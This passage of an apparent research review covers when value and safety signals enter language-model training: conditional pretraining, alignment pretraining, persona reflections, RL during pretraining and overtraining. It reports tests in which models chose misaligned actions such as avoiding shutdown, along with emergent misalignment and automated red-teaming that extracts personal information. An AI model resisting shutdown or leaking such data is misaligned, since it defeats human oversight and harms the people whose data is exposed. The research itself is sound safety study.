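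The most successful method was conditional training. It divides each document into segments x¹, …, xⁿ, usually sentences or lines of code, and puts a marker cⁱ before each one. The marker means "good" if the segment's score R(xⁱ) reaches a threshold t, and "bad" otherwise. Training then maximises

ln π(c¹, x¹, …, cⁿ, xⁿ)

which is the ordinary next-token objective applied to the text with its markers. An insulting forum post can still teach the model grammar and facts, but the model learns to expect such writing after a "bad" marker. When people use the model, they start its output with a "good" marker.

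Korbak and colleagues trained small models of 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens. Conditional training lowered the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. For the timing comparison, they took ordinary models that had completed 50% or 90% of pretraining and used conditional training for the rest. The scores for personal information, which count detected items per character, were:

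| Tokens with preference markers | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| All 3.32 billion | 0.0013 |
| Last 1.66 billion | 0.0018 |
| Last 300 million, approximately | 0.0023 |

The models had the same architecture and were trained on the same batches of text in the same order. Including preferences from the start also made models harder to attack. When another language model searched for prompts that would elicit personal information, the model trained with preferences throughout revealed as much after ten rounds as a fine-tuned model did after one.

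But the model with early preferences was trained on twice as much marked text as one late model and about eleven times as much as the other. The three scores in the table lie close to a straight line when plotted against the amount of marked text, so the amount alone could explain them. Korbak and colleagues also link the result to the quantity of feedback. To separate quantity from timing, they would have needed to train a model on 1.66 billion marked tokens first and ordinary text afterwards.

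Conditional training also shows why it is useful to distinguish changing the data from changing the loss. It adds markers to the data and keeps the usual loss. Reward-weighted regression, tested in the same experiment, changes the loss by multiplying each segment's log-probability by exp(R/β), where β controls how strongly the reward counts. This reduced undesirable text only slightly and made the models less capable. Conditional training, which gave the model something more to predict, worked best among the early signals.

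### Teaching values early or late

Three experiments from 2026 again changed the training text and kept the next-token loss. They concern alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Some models' training data also included synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in difficult situations. The researchers then asked each model to choose between two actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding a shutdown.

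The extra documents lowered the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. On questions from sources for which no such documents existed, the share fell from 40% to 6%. The difference remained after later fine-tuning on conversations and preferences. Models instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless made misaligned choices 34% of the time without the documents and 9% with them.

Starting early made little difference, though. In the comparison of training stages, models that read the documents throughout made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 15.2% for models that read them only in a short extra phase at the end. With one training run of each kind, the two-point gap could easily be chance, and the early models read about ten times as many synthetic documents, which would favour them anyway. Tice and colleagues also found that their method did not prevent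 emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes a model misbehave more widely.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied the starting point more finely and also probed the representations. They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, using only safe text until 0%, 20% or 60% of the way through training. From that point they added rewritten versions of harmful text, examples of refusals and, in some models, a marker for harmful content. A fourth kind of model read only safe text throughout.

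With ordinary sampling, the models whose additions started at 20% or 60% usually gave the safest answers. With a search that uses the marker to discard dangerous continuations, starting from the beginning worked best. Linear probes of the last layer also separated safe from harmful text better when the additions came early, especially if they included the marker, so the timing that produced the clearest separation did not always produce the safest behaviour.

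Earlier starts again meant more safety data. Sam and colleagues point out that more data did not consistently produce safer answers, so quantity alone can't explain the behaviour. This argument doesn't apply to the probes, which improved with earlier starts, possibly just because the model had more training in distinguishing the two kinds of text.

### The closest match between early and late

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) controlled the amount much better. They wrote a constitution, a list of values for an AI assistant, and had another model add reflections to about 10% of the pretraining documents. The reflections average 53 tokens and comment on the preceding text in the assistant's first-person voice.

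The early model trained on these reflections throughout pretraining. The late model first trained on the documents without them, then was given the same documents again near the end of pretraining with the reflections added. On this second pass, only the reflections contributed to the loss. Both models therefore trained on the same set of tokens, and both then had identical fine-tuning on conversations. The table gives the early model's lead in percentage points.

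| Test | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding risky choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas | about 4 | 19 |
| Harder questions about the constitution | about 7 | 14 |

The larger late model did no better on the dilemmas than a model that had never read any reflections. But it resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to obtain harmful answers) at least as well as the early model. A model that read the reflections both throughout training and at the end had the advantages of both schedules. So whether early training helps depends on the behaviour.

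The early models also kept their lead on questions about values when Minder and colleagues varied the share of safety examples in fine-tuning from zero to 60%. They were still ahead after training on chemistry texts, although every model became worse. Adding back 3,000 safety examples alongside 60,000 chemistry examples restored most of what the models had lost.

However, the early model had an advantage on the dilemmas only when the fine-tuning conversations used the same voice as the reflections. It gained little when the conversations contained ordinary answers to the same requests. Evidently, an early signal can leave something in a model that later training has to connect to the model's behaviour.

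This is the strongest evidence here that order matters for a language model, but the early and late models were not perfectly matched. The late model processed about 55 billion tokens a second time as context, so it used more computation, which makes its weaker results more striking. But its reflections were added while the learning rate was falling, which may have limited their effect. Repeating the late phase at a higher learning rate would test this.

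Another difference may matter more. The early model learned to predict each document and its reflection together, while the late model learned the documents first and then the reflections, when the documents no longer contributed to the loss. In a separate test on the smaller model, reflections from the start had almost no effect on knowledge of the constitution when the harmful documents did not contribute to the loss. The early model's advantage might therefore come from learning a document and its reflection together, whenever that happens. Training a late model with the loss on the documents included in its second reading could help settle this.

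The results come from one random seed, so they may partly reflect chance. The larger and smaller models also differed in how much text they were trained on, so it is unclear whether model size or the amount of text made the lead grow. The late result differs sharply from Tice and colleagues' finding that a short late phase recovered most of the benefit. Their documents described AI systems facing dilemmas much like those in the test, while Minder and colleagues' models had to generalise from reflections on ordinary web pages. Early exposure may matter more when a model has to generalise further.

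Later reinforcement learning could still erase such differences. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports mixed evidence on late pretraining with documents about values. In one earlier study, the effects persisted through reinforcement learning. In another, they tended to disappear after training for reasoning and brought no clear improvement in more realistic tests. Minder and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning and leave open whether their early advantage would survive reinforcement learning.

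### Rewards and reasoning before pretraining ends

NVIDIA researchers have brought reinforcement learning itself into pretraining, which changes the loss. In *RLP* (2025), the model writes out a chain of reasoning before it predicts the next token of an ordinary document. Its reward is the improvement in the prediction:

r = ln p(next token | context, reasoning) − ln p(next token | context)

If the reasoning raises the probability of the correct token from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward is ln 3, or about 1.1. Reasoning that makes the token less likely gets a negative reward. The reward needs no human judge or answer key, so the method works on any text. It raised the average score of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small pretrained model, on eight tests of mathematics and science by 19%.

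Sutton would presumably not count this reward as a goal, since the model still only predicts text. The gain also shows that the extra training helped, but not that it had to come early. Testing that would require a comparison with a model that received the same reward, for the same amount of computation, after its other training.

*Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025), also from NVIDIA, changes the data instead. It pretrains 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on a trillion tokens and introduces reasoning examples, of a kind usually reserved for fine-tuning, at different stages. This design can isolate the effect of timing if every model receives the same examples in total. If the models given reasoning examples early also receive more of them, the design has the same difficulty as Korbak and colleagues' comparison.

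Engineers can also interrupt pretraining to test whether a goal can be added before it ends. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning with checked answers to models at several points during pretraining. This was effective early, and on school mathematics the results were competitive with those of the standard sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. As with the Rubik's Cube networks, how well it worked depended on how well the model already performed, but rewards can evidently be useful before pretraining is complete. To learn whether the order had a lasting effect, a researcher would then resume pretraining and compare the result with a model that received the same rewards at the end.

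### When more pretraining makes a model harder to change

If model-first training has a hidden drawback, that drawback should grow with the length of the goal-free phase. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found that models pretrained for longer sometimes performed worse after fine-tuning, an effect it calls catastrophic overtraining. The effect appeared in models of several sizes and architectures. The paper's theoretical analysis implies that the drop in performance is worst when the pretraining and fine-tuning tasks conflict, and that limiting how far fine-tuning moves the weights may not prevent it.

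A simple calculation shows how a better pretrained model can be easier to damage. Near a low point of the pretraining loss, moving a weight by δ raises that loss by about

½hδ²

where h is the curvature, or how steeply the loss rises on either side. With h = 1 and δ = 0.1, the increase is 0.005. If further pretraining finds a slightly lower but narrower valley with h = 4, the same change costs 0.02. The longer-trained model starts ahead but can lose more of what it knows during fine-tuning.

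The problem may, however, come from learning-rate decay rather than the length of pretraining. Decay is the usual practice of taking smaller and smaller steps towards the end of training. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) argues that these small steps let a network settle into a narrow valley in the loss that larger steps would jump out of, and that fine-tuning then causes more forgetting. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues for leaving the decay out. Its experiments include billion-parameter models trained on 2 trillion tokens, about 100 times the amount usually considered the best use of computing power for that size.

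On this account, engineers could keep a long goal-free phase and still leave the model easy to change. They shouldn't rely on this entirely, because the blurred-image networks still had a critical period when the learning rate was constant. Springer and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining rather than the order of training. Their result bears mainly on the repair claim, since it suggests that the difficulty of adding a goal depends on how the earlier phase ended. They did not establish how much the optimiser, the data and the pretraining objective influence the effect.

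### What a clean test would need

The jet-engine simulator TurboSens would be a good place to test order, because it records the true wear and fouling that an encoder might keep or lose. A researcher would first record sensor readings under a fixed maintenance schedule, so that no agent's goal could influence the data. Every network would have the same encoder and train with two losses, one for predicting future latents and one for predicting reward and value. The batches assigned to each loss would be the same for every network, and only their order would change:

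| Schedule | First part | Second part | Final part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late goal | Prediction | Reward and value | Both losses |
| Early goal | Reward and value | Prediction | Both losses |
| Goal throughout | Both, in alternation | Both, in alternation | Both losses |

The final part of training has to use the same data, weighting of the losses and number of updates in every schedule. The learning rate should stay constant, or restart in the same way for each part, so that neither loss is always trained with small steps. Each schedule also needs several runs from different random initial weights. Training a copy of the late-goal network with its encoder frozen after the first part would show how much of any disadvantage comes from freezing.

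Another control would shuffle the order of the early rewards, much as Che and colleagues used a coin flip. If shuffled rewards had the same lasting effect as real ones, the effect would come from early training of any kind, not from the goal.

After each part, experimenters should use linear and more flexible probes to measure how well the encoder has kept information about wear and fouling. They should then train a separate policy on each encoder, using the same method, to measure how useful the representation is for the original reward and for a new one, such as replacing worn components in time. Both measurements are needed because a policy can score well without this information, and a probe can find information that no policy uses.

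The researcher should also compare the networks throughout the final part, not only at the end. Suppose the late-goal network starts that part 10 points behind. If the gap halves every 20,000 updates, it will be below one point after 80,000, and the late goal will have caused a delay that can be measured in updates. If the gap instead levels off at 4 points and stays there through several times as much training, the result supports the claim that order matters, at least for that network and task.

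When agents train on fixed recordings, their goals don't influence what they see. In a second version of the experiment, each agent would collect its own data over the same total number of steps. Comparing the two versions would show how much of an early goal's effect comes from the training signal and how much comes from the data the goal leads the agent to collect.
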